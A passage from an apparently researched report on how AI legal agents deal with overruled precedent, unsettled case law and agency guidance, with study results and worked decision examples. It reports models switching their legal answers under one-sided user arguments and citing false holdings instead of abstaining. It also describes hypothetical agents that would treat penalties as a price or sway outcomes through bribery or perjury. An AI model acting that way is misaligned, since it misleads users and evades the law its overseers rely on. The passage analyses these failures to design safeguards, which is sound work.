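|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendments | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendments | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
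| ChatGPT-5.2, earlier law | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier law | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, earlier law | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

Filtering gave the best results for every model, and how the system then chose its passages made little difference. Removing the filter in a smaller test reduced accuracy substantially. Some answers reached the right outcome without sound reasoning, and on the recent amendments, only about half of the answers in the filtered settings had fully correct reasoning.

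The questions also suited the method because each stated the relevant date. A real client may describe a contract signed in 2019, changed in 2021 and broken in 2024, leaving the system to decide which date governs each issue. Filtering helps only if the model searches. In the Thai study, a historical index raised scores on repealed law by 1.51 points for Muse Glimmer 30B, which searched often, but did not raise them for models that rarely searched.

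Web search was less dependable. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on earlier law by 28 percentage points but slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions set after October 2014 than on older ones, compared with about 0.05 higher in the other settings. Prior and colleagues think search engines favor current versions of a statute, which would help with questions about a new amendment but hurt with those about an old dispute.

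To filter case law, a system needs a record of which propositions were good law in which court and when. It cannot use the date of the opinion instead. Removing every opinion issued before 2022 would eliminate *Casey*, but it would also eliminate most of the country's binding precedents and keep any later opinion that mistakenly relied on *Casey*.

### Checking answers with a citator

A tool can look up each cited case in a citator before it shows the answer. This catches a direct citation to an overruled case if the citator has the right label. It would not have caught the *Casey* error, because the cited case was *Reynolds* and its signal was positive. To catch it, the tool would also have to check the cases that the quoted passage relies on.

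Checking whether cases are still good law only after the answer is written can make an error harder to find. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and then removed citations to cases the citator had red-flagged. If so, the tool kept the bad rule and removed the citation that could have alerted the reader. A safer design would remove passages from flagged cases before the model reads them, or delete the sentence along with its citation.

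### A second model as reviewer

Developers can also ask a second model to review an answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether such reviewers detect that a cited document is no longer in force. The study used internet technical standards because their publisher keeps a reliable index of which standard replaced which. Four models each reviewed 48 answers that cited a replaced standard, along with correct answers for comparison.

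With an accurate record of replacements, the reviewers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. An ordinary lookup in the record would have caught all 48 without a language model. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The reviewers could still see the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards.

| Reviewer | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) | Caught when warned that the record was incomplete (of 24) | False alarms from the texts alone (of 48) |
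|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Every reviewer performed worse with the incomplete record. Changing its entry from "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" did not restore their performance. The same could happen with a citator, because a reviewer that takes a missing flag as approval will miss the cases that the editors failed to flag.

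The false alarms in the last column concern standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced. The nearest legal equivalent is a precedent that later courts have limited without overruling. Suppose GPT-5.5 checked 100 precedents, of which courts had overruled five and only limited the rest. At the same rates, it would find about five overrulings and wrongly flag 16 valid cases. An agent that discarded every flagged case would lose about three times as many valid precedents as overruled ones.

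It is better to keep the two checks apart. A program could look up the record and separately have the reviewer compare the texts without it. A person could then examine each case where the checks disagree. By Shah and colleagues' counts, the lookup would have caught the 24 errors still in the record and Gemini 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47 out of 48. When given the incomplete record, Gemini caught only 25.

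Court opinions would probably be harder for reviewers than these standards, because an overruling opinion almost never shares a name with the case it overrules. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, which made the replacement easier to spot. In the 15 pairs with different titles, Claude caught seven errors and Gemma caught two.

### A search tool without case law

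In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built while working with New Jersey's public defender office. They decided that they could not yet solve the problem. They first tried a chatbot with access to a small set of the office's briefs. Experienced defenders submitted 100 questions, and 66 of the answers had problems, such as invented citations or a failure to address the legal context.

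The team also considered a search engine for all state and federal case law, but left it out because it might return opinions that were no longer good law, and they could not reliably detect such opinions. Commercial services have this information, but Stammbach and colleagues regard automatic detection as an unsolved research problem. They cite an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

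The tool searches 2,896 of the defenders' office's own appellate briefs, along with internal documents and public directives. A language model summarizes the results but does not write new arguments. Defenders already trusted these briefs, and some of the other documents include warnings about overturned cases. In later trials, defenders rated passages and judged 66% of them relevant.

This choice reduces the risk of outdated law but doesn't remove it. The briefs go back 25 years, and an old brief can repeat an overruled rule just as *Reynolds* did. The tool shows when each brief was filed, but a defender still has to check whether the cases cited in the brief are good law.

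## Deciding what to do when case law is unsettled

Even a complete and current record of the cases leaves some questions open. For example, the restaurant chain's agent may find that the Seventh Circuit has never ruled on what an employer in Illinois owes for an illegal firing, but the agent still has to act, refuse or ask someone.

### Its own reading or a court's

O'Keefe and colleagues describe two ways for a law-following agent to judge whether an act is illegal. It could study the statutes and cases and rely on its own conclusion, or it could predict how a court would rule.

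An agent can apply its own reading of the law to any question, whether or not a lawsuit is likely. But that reading might be radically unorthodox, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents willing to act on such readings would threaten the stability of the legal order. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an agent had interpreted the law in good faith or rationalized what the user wanted. On some questions the law may be indeterminate, so even a perfect interpreter would find no answer.

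An agent that predicts how courts will rule bases its decision on the judgment of people whom the legal system already authorizes to settle disputes. The idea goes back to an 1897 essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer for doing or omitting something. Holmes imagined a "bad man" who wants only to avoid penalties.

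Critics object that Holmes described law only from the outside. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that people who accept a rule use it to guide their conduct and to criticize those who break it. Judges also can't use the theory, because they can't find out what the law is by predicting their own rulings. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that predicting rulings may be a sensible way to decide how to act when the law is uncertain, even if Holmes was wrong about what law is. That is a good answer for an agent that has to obey the law, but not for an AI system that decides cases itself.

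Prediction also has practical limits, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. If a government agent predicted only penalties, it would not treat such a rule as a constraint, however clear the wording. The agent could instead predict how a court would rule if a case were brought, but it might find few similar decisions to rely on.

A capable agent may also be able to influence the outcome it is predicting. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want it to count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to issue a pardon. Each of these would make a penalty less likely without making the act more lawful.

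Interpreting the precedent and predicting what judges will do can give different answers. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The original researchers varied whether the precedent favored the defendant, and whether the defendant regretted the war or mocked the tribunal. Regret was legally irrelevant, but the judges tended to discount the precedent and favor the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, and other models mostly did the same. An agent that relied on its own reading would sometimes have been wrong about what those judges would do.

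### The Erie guess

When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court over a matter of state law, *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938) requires the judge to apply the state's own law. If the state's decisions are inconclusive, the judge predicts how its highest court would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an *Erie guess*.

Suppose a federal judge must apply state law, but the state's highest court has never decided whether landlords must warn tenants about a neighbor's dangerous dog. The judge would predict how that court would rule by looking at its rulings on similar dangers, its dicta, and decisions by the state's lower courts. The prediction decides the case at hand but does not bind the state's courts. Many states also let the federal court send the question to their highest court.

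Some grounds for predicting how a court will rule are improper even if they make the prediction more accurate. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow an example from the law professor Stephen Sachs, in which the swing justice on a state's court is easy to bribe. A federal judge predicting that court's ruling may not take this into account, because it has no bearing on what the state's law is. O'Keefe and colleagues want to constrain an agent's predictions in the same way.

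A judge's ideology is harder to classify. A known view about how to read statutes is relevant to the legal question, but party membership is relevant only to forecasting the ruling. One workable test is to exclude from the legal question anything a lawyer could not properly argue in a brief. This would also exclude the sympathy that influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment.

The agent also has to choose which court's decision to predict. In the autumn of 2025, an agent that followed its prediction of the Supreme Court's ruling would have abandoned *Humphrey's Executor* while the case still bound trial judges. An agent should use prediction only where no binding precedent applies.

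### How well software predicts judges

Most of the evidence on predicting court decisions comes from the Supreme Court. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) trained a language model on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 56 cases of the 2024 term. The model correctly predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse in 82% of those cases, compared with 76% for a crowd of human forecasters. The Court takes many cases in order to reverse them, so always guessing "reverse" would have been right 73% of the time, or in five fewer cases than the model.

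Its probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, meaning outcomes it rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. An agent needs calibration as well as accuracy because it has to know how much doubt remains.

But Stiglitz's model used the briefs and the oral argument, which an agent deciding whether to act doesn't have because nobody has sued yet. Stiglitz also trained a version without the oral argument. Its results work out to 40 correct predictions, one fewer than always guessing "reverse" would have made.

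*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the following term. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's usual ideological divisions rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow grounds. Knowing how the nine justices usually vote does little to help an agent whose question would go to an unknown district judge.

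### Weighing the authorities

There appears to be no accepted scale for ranking unsettled authorities. The table suggests one that follows from the ordinary rules of precedent.

| What to check | How to use it |
|---|---|
| Rank of the court | A binding holding settles the question for now. Without one, start with the reviewing court's holdings on related questions and its dicta, then other courts of appeals, then district courts |
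| Reasoning | Give more weight to an opinion that analyzes the point and answers the opposing argument than to one that decides it in a sentence |
| Number of courts agreeing | Count each court that examined the question for itself. Add little for courts that adopted another's reasoning |
| Recency | Prefer a newer decision if it takes account of a change in the law, such as *Loper Bright*. The date alone adds little |
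| Pending review | Keep following the current law, but treat any prediction about a later lawsuit as less certain |

An agent shouldn't just count the courts on each side, because the larger side's rulings may be outdated, as in the Clean Water Act split. It should also consider any pending review, because a court may later judge an action under a rule announced after the action was taken. An agency's view of the law is further evidence.

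A program should take each court's rank from court records, not leave a language model to infer it. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models treat law as "unstructured text rather than binding precedent".

### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a retailer asks its AI agent to send customers' purchase records to a contractor for analysis. A federal statute forbids "disclosing" such records without consent, and courts disagree about whether sending them to a contractor counts as disclosure. The retailer's own circuit has not ruled on the question.

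The agent starts with even odds that the transfer is lawful and multiplies them by a number for each authority, which is above 1 if the authority supports the transfer and below 1 if it weighs against it.

| Authority | Multiplier | Odds that the transfer is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 |
| Circuit A allows it after a full analysis | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Circuit B allows it, mostly adopting A's reasoning | 1.25 | 2.5 to 1 |
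| The retailer's own circuit suggests in a dictum that it is lawful | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Circuit C forbids it in a newer opinion that answers A's arguments | 0.5 | 2.5 to 1 |
| A district judge in the retailer's circuit forbids it | 0.8 | 2 to 1 |

Odds of 2 to 1 mean a probability of 2/3, or about 67%. A real system would need multipliers based on evidence. Developers could estimate these from past cases in which a court faced a question for the first time, like the 1,300 that Taboni collected, by checking how often the court agreed with each kind of authority.

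An illegal transfer would cost $30,000 in harm and penalties. Refusing a lawful one would cost the retailer $9,000 in lost business. The agent can also ask the retailer's lawyer. For $2,000 in fees and delay, the lawyer can get the customers' consent, which makes the transfer lawful under either reading. If *p* is the probability that the transfer is lawful without consent, the expected costs are

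acting = 30,000 × (1 − *p*), refusing = 9,000 × *p*, asking = 2,000.

| Probability that it is lawful | Acting | Refusing | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $27,000 | $900 | $2,000 | Refuse |
| 67% | $10,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | Ask |
| 80% | $6,000 | $7,200 | $2,000 | Ask |
| 95% | $1,500 | $8,550 | $2,000 | Act |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability *p* is between about 22% and 93%. The agent should refuse below that range and act above it. If nobody is available to ask, the threshold for acting is about 77%, where 30,000 × (1 − *p*) equals 9,000 × *p*, so the agent would refuse at 67%.

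One missing case could reverse that decision. If the tracker lacked Circuit C's opinion, the odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%, and an agent with nobody to ask would make the transfer. If the Supreme Court had already agreed to settle the question, waiting would be the best choice as long as the delay cost less than $2,000.

Kolt and colleagues note that under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a human agent can become obliged to seek clarification from the person they work for.

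### Whether benefit should count

An agent that relied only on this arithmetic would treat the penalty as a price, like Holmes's bad man, and would sometimes break the law for profit. Suppose the transfer is worth $1 million and has a 5% chance of being lawful. The expected cost would be $28,500 for acting and $50,000 for refusing, so an agent with nobody to ask would go ahead even though the act is 95% likely to be illegal.

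A better design first sets a minimum probability that an action is lawful, and no benefit can lower that minimum. If the minimum is 90% and a transfer is only 67% likely to be lawful, the agent may not make it on its own authority, whatever the transfer is worth. The agent then compares the downsides of the remaining options. The minimum should be highest where the action could be a serious crime or violate constitutional rights.

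Whoever chooses the minimum still has to trade legality against benefit. If it were 100%, the agent would refuse almost anything new. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes be able to take actions it predicts may be unlawful, at least under some laws. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues adds that automated compliance could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. Setting a minimum does let people make the trade-off for a whole class of acts before anyone knows how profitable a particular violation would be.

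Human approval should also have limits. A lawyer may know of a case that the agent missed, or may take responsibility for a reasonable position on an open question. But if the odds are 19 to 1 that an act is unlawful, a manager's approval doesn't make it lawful.

### Whether a model can supply the probability

In 2007 Virginia's highest court removed a judge from office for tossing a coin in a child custody case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found an element of chance in language models' answers too. They took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented, and had a model summarize the facts and each side's best arguments and change the names. They then asked three other models 20 times each which side should win each case, using the settings that minimize randomness. They counted a model as unstable on a question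 unless all 20 of its answers matched.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

OpenAI's o1, which did not allow the low-randomness setting, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the same considerations.

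Low agreement with the courts is understandable, since the judges were divided and had far more to read than a summary. The weak link between consistency and accuracy is more worrying. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on almost 90% of the questions, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. An agent therefore can't estimate the probability that an act is lawful by asking a model repeatedly and counting the answers. Asking a second model is also a weak check, because the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time and may share the same bias. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites a similar result about the ordinary meaning of words, in which GPT-5's answers with extended reasoning changed little when the questions were reworded but still matched human judgments poorly.

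In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested newer models on 15 split decisions from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Other models wrote the arguments for each side. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% for the least stable small model.

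The quality of the advocate mattered as well. Suttle and Lillis assigned sides at random, yet the strongest advocate beat the weakest in about 66% to 79% of trials when a large commercial model was the judge. Some of this influence is desirable, because a good judge should respond to a good argument.

One-sided arguments are a bigger problem for agents, because users who want something done will usually supply them. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only an argument against its original answer, it changed sides in 11% to 18% of trials. When they presented the argument as a user's reply to that answer, it changed sides in 55% to 66%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6% to 11%. Developers should therefore have the agent assess legality separately from its conversation with the user, running the assessment twice with both sides' arguments and swapping their order the second time.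 If the two answers differ, the agent should treat the question as open.

Models also tend to choose an authority when none fits. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models 5,314 passages from US opinions, each missing the description of a cited case's holding. The models had to choose the holding from a list or answer "none". For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case. Six generative models wrongly picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81% and GPT-6 Luna at 67%. They were mostly small, cheap models using little reasoning, so the strongest models may do better. An agent that does this would report a precedent on a question no court has decided.

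Demir also tested "decision models", a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages. But it answered "none" for 26% of the passages that had a correct holding, compared with fewer than 8% for the generative models.

Using both types of model together reduced wrong citations but increased needless reviews. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding for 18.4% of passages and needlessly sent 3.0% to a person. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and needless reviews rose to 12.7%. Per 100 passages, the check prevented 9.0 wrong citations and added 9.7 needless reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless review. A false precedent that leads an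 agent to break the law will usually be far more harmful than a needless review.

Some cases will be close even for a well-calibrated model. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Eric Posner, who co-wrote *Judge AI*, said he wants a human to flip the coin in such cases "so we can argue about it".

### Fewer test cases

Courts can change the law only when someone brings them a case. Stiglitz argues that people who rely too heavily on predictions will settle or drop the cases they expect to lose, which gives courts fewer chances to reconsider old rules. Before *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), even Thurgood Marshall, who led the challenge to school segregation, doubted that most justices were ready to overrule "separate but equal". A model trained on past decisions would probably have predicted defeat. Stiglitz expects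 legal change to slow rather than stop. Much of the slowdown would occur in ordinary cases, in which courts adapt the law gradually by distinguishing precedents.

An agent can refuse to break a rule and still help someone challenge it. The families in *Brown* went to court without breaking the segregation laws, so even an agent that strictly follows the law could have drafted their complaint. If a client has a good-faith argument, an agent should help bring the case even if the client will probably lose.

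Some test cases do require someone to break the rule first. State Oil's contract with Khan in effect set a maximum price while *Albrecht* still made that illegal. An agent that followed *Albrecht* would have refused to draft the contract, and the Supreme Court would have needed another case to overrule *Albrecht*. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. People can still draft such contracts themselves and accept the risk, but they will do so less often as agents do more of this work.

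Cheaper legal work may have the opposite effect. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) suggests that AI could increase the burden on courts and make precedent shift faster in some areas of law. Both effects are still forecasts, and it isn't clear which will be larger.

### One judge and every agent

O'Keefe and colleagues propose randomly chosen panels of district judges so that no single judge could change how every agent behaves. They point out that a single judge, even one acting in good faith, could spread an unusual view to every agent, and would face more pressure from people who want to control what agents do. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases.

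Suppose one judge in ten holds an unusual view and judges vote independently. A single judge chosen at random would adopt that view 10% of the time. On a three-judge panel at least two would have to hold it, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. Random selection also prevents plaintiffs from choosing a sympathetic judge. A panel is much less help when the judiciary as a whole is divided. If 40% of judges hold a view, a panel will adopt it about 35% of the time.

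Creating these panels would probably take legislation. In the meantime, developers can give a district judge's ruling only the weight that the ordinary rules of precedent allow. In the retailer's case, the ruling lowered the probability that the transfer was lawful from 71% to 67%.

Even a small change can affect many agents if they all use the same cutoff. With a cutoff of 70%, that ruling would stop every such agent in the circuit from making similar transfers on its own authority. Developers can reduce this effect by having agents refer acts near the cutoff to the responsible lawyers, who may know of a pending appeal or a lawful alternative and will not all reach the same decision.

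## How much weight agency guidance and other soft law should get

An agent that finds no binding precedent may still find an agency's view of the question, in anything from a regulation to a help page. Some of these texts have the force of law, while others only record what the agency thinks. Even after *Loper Bright*, many judges consult an agency's reading of a statute, and agencies rely on it when deciding whom to pursue.

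### What each kind of text can do

| Text | Whom it binds | How the agency can withdraw it | Whether relying on it protects anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule made after notice and comment | The public and the agency, unless a court finds the rule unlawful | Usually only through another round of notice and comment | Usually, while the rule stands |
| Interpretive rule, which explains what the agency thinks a statute or regulation means | Nobody outside the agency | By publishing a new interpretation | Only if a statute provides a defense or a court finds a penalty unfair |
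| Policy statement, which announces how the agency plans to use its discretion | Nobody outside the agency, which usually stays free to depart from it | By announcing a new policy | Rarely, though the agency may have to explain a change that upsets people's plans |
| Other guidance, such as manuals and answers to common questions | Nobody outside the agency | By editing or deleting it | Rarely |
| Enforcement letter, such as a warning or a promise not to act | At most, the office that sent it | By sending another letter | Sometimes the recipient, but only against that agency |

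An agency can change its interpretation quickly. In 2006 the US Department of Labor said in a letter that mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay. In 2010 it reversed this position without first asking for public comments, and the Supreme Court allowed this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Employers who had followed the 2006 letter had some protection, because federal wage law gives a defense to those who rely in good faith on a written interpretation from the right official. Many other statutes have no such defense.

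Letters from agency staff protect even fewer people. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission sometimes write that they will not recommend action against a company's plan, but the commissioners can still disagree, and an investor can still sue.

An agency's label doesn't determine whether a text is guidance or a binding rule. Courts have sometimes struck down "guidance" because the agency enforced it as binding without first taking public comment. A tracking program should therefore record how the agency made each text as well as its title. It should also save a dated copy, since an agency can delete a web page without leaving a record that a citator would pick up.

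### Weighing one agency ruling

*Skidmore* weight is named after a 1944 case in which meat-packing workers sought overtime pay for nights they spent on call in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published views on waiting time. The Supreme Court wrote that such views do not bind judges, and that their weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, whether it has been consistent, and anything else that gives the view "power to persuade".

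A ruling about faxes shows how the factors work. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars companies from sending unsolicited advertisements to a "telephone facsimile machine" without an opt-out notice. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an online fax service, which delivers faxes by email or through a website, is not such a machine.

The ruling's thoroughness counts modestly in its favor. An FCC bureau issued it in response to a company's petition and addressed the exact question, but the commissioners did not vote on it.

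The Act's definition covers equipment that can transcribe a signal from a regular telephone line onto paper, and the FCC reasoned that an online service cannot print anything itself. That reasoning is arguable, since a challenger could answer that the customer's computer and printer can do the printing.

The bureau's inconsistency is a reason to give the 2019 ruling less weight. In 2015 the same bureau had decided that the Act covers a fax sent over a telephone line and received as an email attachment. The 2019 ruling also came 28 years after the Act, so it is weak evidence of what the words meant to Congress. On the other hand, the FCC probably knows more than most judges about how fax services work.

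On balance, the ruling deserves some weight, but not enough to outweigh a strong argument from the Act's wording. A tracker should record the reasons for this assessment, because another reversal by the FCC would reduce the weight further.

### Trial courts may disagree with the agency

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) concerned the same ruling. McLaughlin had sued over advertisements that a McKesson subsidiary faxed to medical offices in 2009 and 2010, and the FCC issued its ruling while the suit was pending. The Hobbs Act gives people 60 days to challenge certain FCC orders in a court of appeals. The trial judge followed Ninth Circuit precedent and concluded that the ruling was therefore binding. That eliminated the claims about online faxes and left McLaughlin with 12 faxes received on a traditional machine, worth $6,000 at $500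 each.

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. It held that a district court in such a case must interpret the statute independently, while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's interpretation.

The holding does not cover statutes that expressly bar courts from reviewing an agency action in an enforcement case. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act do this for certain agency actions, so a company that missed the deadline to challenge one of those actions generally cannot contest it later. The Hobbs Act has no such provision. A tracker needs to record which rule applies to each agency action, or some users will wrongly believe they can wait to be sued before they object.

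Lower courts soon applied *McLaughlin* to other FCC positions. In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, decided on July 14, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that a provision allowing people to sue over a "telephone call" does not let them sue over unwanted text messages. The FCC had treated texts as calls, but it had never made a rule defining the term for that provision. The court said the FCC's view "doesn't inform our understanding" of it (McTigue, Slawe and colleagues, 2026, *7th Circuit Finds That the Private Right of Action in Section 227(c)*). An agency's reading of a neighboring provision may therefore carry very little weight.

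McTigue and colleagues, who call many of these suits abusive in their law firm's account, welcome the decision as persuasive for courts elsewhere. District courts had disagreed on the question. The Ninth Circuit has held that texts are calls, but under a different part of the Act, so the National Law Review expects lawyers to argue over whether there is a real circuit split.

The Fifth Circuit had rejected another FCC position in February. The FCC said in 1992 that people who knowingly give out their phone numbers have in effect agreed to receive calls (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026), but it later required written consent for automated marketing calls to mobile phones. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, the Fifth Circuit found that this requirement went beyond the statute, according to Inside Global Tech's *Fifth Circuit Effectively Nullifies FCC Prior Express Written Consent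 Requirement* (2026). The court did not strike down the regulation, however, so JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* warns that companies still need written consent where courts have not disturbed the rule. A program that checked only the regulation's text would therefore miss the change in Texas, but marking the regulation "invalid" would be wrong for most of the country.

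### When an agency interprets its own regulation

Courts have given agencies more deference on the meaning of their own regulations. Under *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), judges accepted an agency's interpretation unless it was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the regulation. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) tested that rule. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to 1983, and the dispute turned on whether some service records were "relevant" under a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. The Supreme Court kept *Auer* by a single vote but set five conditions for deferring:

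1. The regulation must remain genuinely ambiguous after the judge has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation.
2. The agency's reading must be reasonable.
3. It must be the agency's official position.
4. It must draw on the agency's expertise.
5. It must reflect fair and considered judgment, so an argument invented for a lawsuit or a reading that unfairly surprises people doesn't qualify.

A program can often use the text's issuer to check the third condition and its date to check part of the fifth. The first condition, that the regulation is ambiguous, requires legal judgment and matters most in practice. Hammond and Walker (2025), in *Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry*, reviewed nearly 1,000 decisions that cited *Kisor* in its first five years. Courts mentioned the first condition in 88.4% of the relevant cases, and in about two-thirds of those they found the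 regulation unambiguous. Agencies won 51.7% of the time when the regulation was unambiguous and 84.4% when it was ambiguous.

When courts deferred to an agency's reading, they went through all five *Kisor* conditions only 42.1% of the time, so software built on the assumption that judges follow the list would misread many opinions. Overall, federal courts upheld agencies' readings 57.0% of the time. Hammond and Walker did not collect decisions from before *Kisor*, so their study can't show whether the conditions made agencies lose more often.

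*Loper Bright* concerned statutes and did not overrule *Auer* or *Kisor*, which govern deference to agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. The Ninth Circuit addressed the issue in *Cascadia Wildlands* in August 2025, and Horvitz & Levy's *After Loper Bright, courts may still defer to an agency’s interpretation* (2025) reports that this deference survives. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Sixth Circuit Highlights Loper Bright’s Impact on Other Deference Regimes* suggests that *Loper Bright* may have fatally undermined the basis for it. Under *Agostini*, lower courts must keep applying *Kisor* unless the Supreme Court overrules it.

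The Court may say more in *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), which it heard on October 13, 2026 and had not decided by December 2. The case concerns the official commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when choosing a prison term. In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Court told courts to follow the commentary unless it conflicts with the guideline it explains. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that the courts of appeals disagree about whether *Kisor* changed that rule. The commentary's definition of a large-capacity magazine raised Beaird's recommended range from 51–63 months to 63–78, according to the *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Cavedon, Bondank and Rutzick, 2026).

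The signs conflict on how the Supreme Court will rule in *Beaird*. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (2026) reports that the Justice Department agrees with Beaird that *Stinson* no longer sets the standard, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend it. The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States* goes further, asking the Court to overrule *Auer* and *Kisor* while keeping *Skidmore*. But at the hearing, the justices seemed skeptical of ending deference to the Sentencing Commission's commentary, and some wondered whether thousands of prisoners would seek new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Justice Gorsuch worried that keeping this deference could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent rejection of deference (Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend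 Loper Bright?*). A tracker should list *Stinson* as under review, with a separate entry for how each circuit applies it now.

### How often agencies win

The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally supports regulation, also counted how often agencies won in the 91 post-*Loper Bright* decisions it reviewed. The table follows *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026), with the last group of cases split by whether the court used a *Skidmore* factor.

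| How the court resolved the legal question | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading and used a *Skidmore* factor | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court chose the best reading without *Skidmore* | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

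Goodwin and Holm report 19% for the cases with clear statutes, but 4 of 19 is 21%. A "win" means the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it rejected the rule for another reason.

The large gap between clear statutes and grants of discretion is less useful for prediction than it looks, because a judge who rejects an agency's reading has a reason to call the statute clear. The category therefore partly depends on the result. An agent that has only the statute doesn't know which category a judge will choose, but it can look for words that usually signal discretion, such as "appropriate", or for an express power to define a term.

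Goodwin and Holm conclude that *Skidmore* makes little difference to outcomes. Their figures are consistent with that, but 15 cases are too few to establish it. Agencies won 8 of them, which would be unsurprising if their true win rate in such cases were anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Some courts also used the *Skidmore* factors against the agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice. *Skidmore* could therefore help agencies in some cases and hurt them in others, leaving their average win rate unchanged.

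Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), by its lawyer Ryan Mulvey, draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. Goodwin had called *Loper Bright* "anti-democratic" in an accompanying blog post, but Mulvey, whose organization wants courts to hold agencies to the limits Congress set, calls the ruling a democratic corrective. He thinks lower courts are converging on how to apply it. He also disputes the idea that judges must first find a statute ambiguous, since *Loper Bright* requires them to find the best reading either way. That is a fair criticism of the framework, but Goodwin and Holm are describing what courts did, and some courts did stop once they found the text clear.

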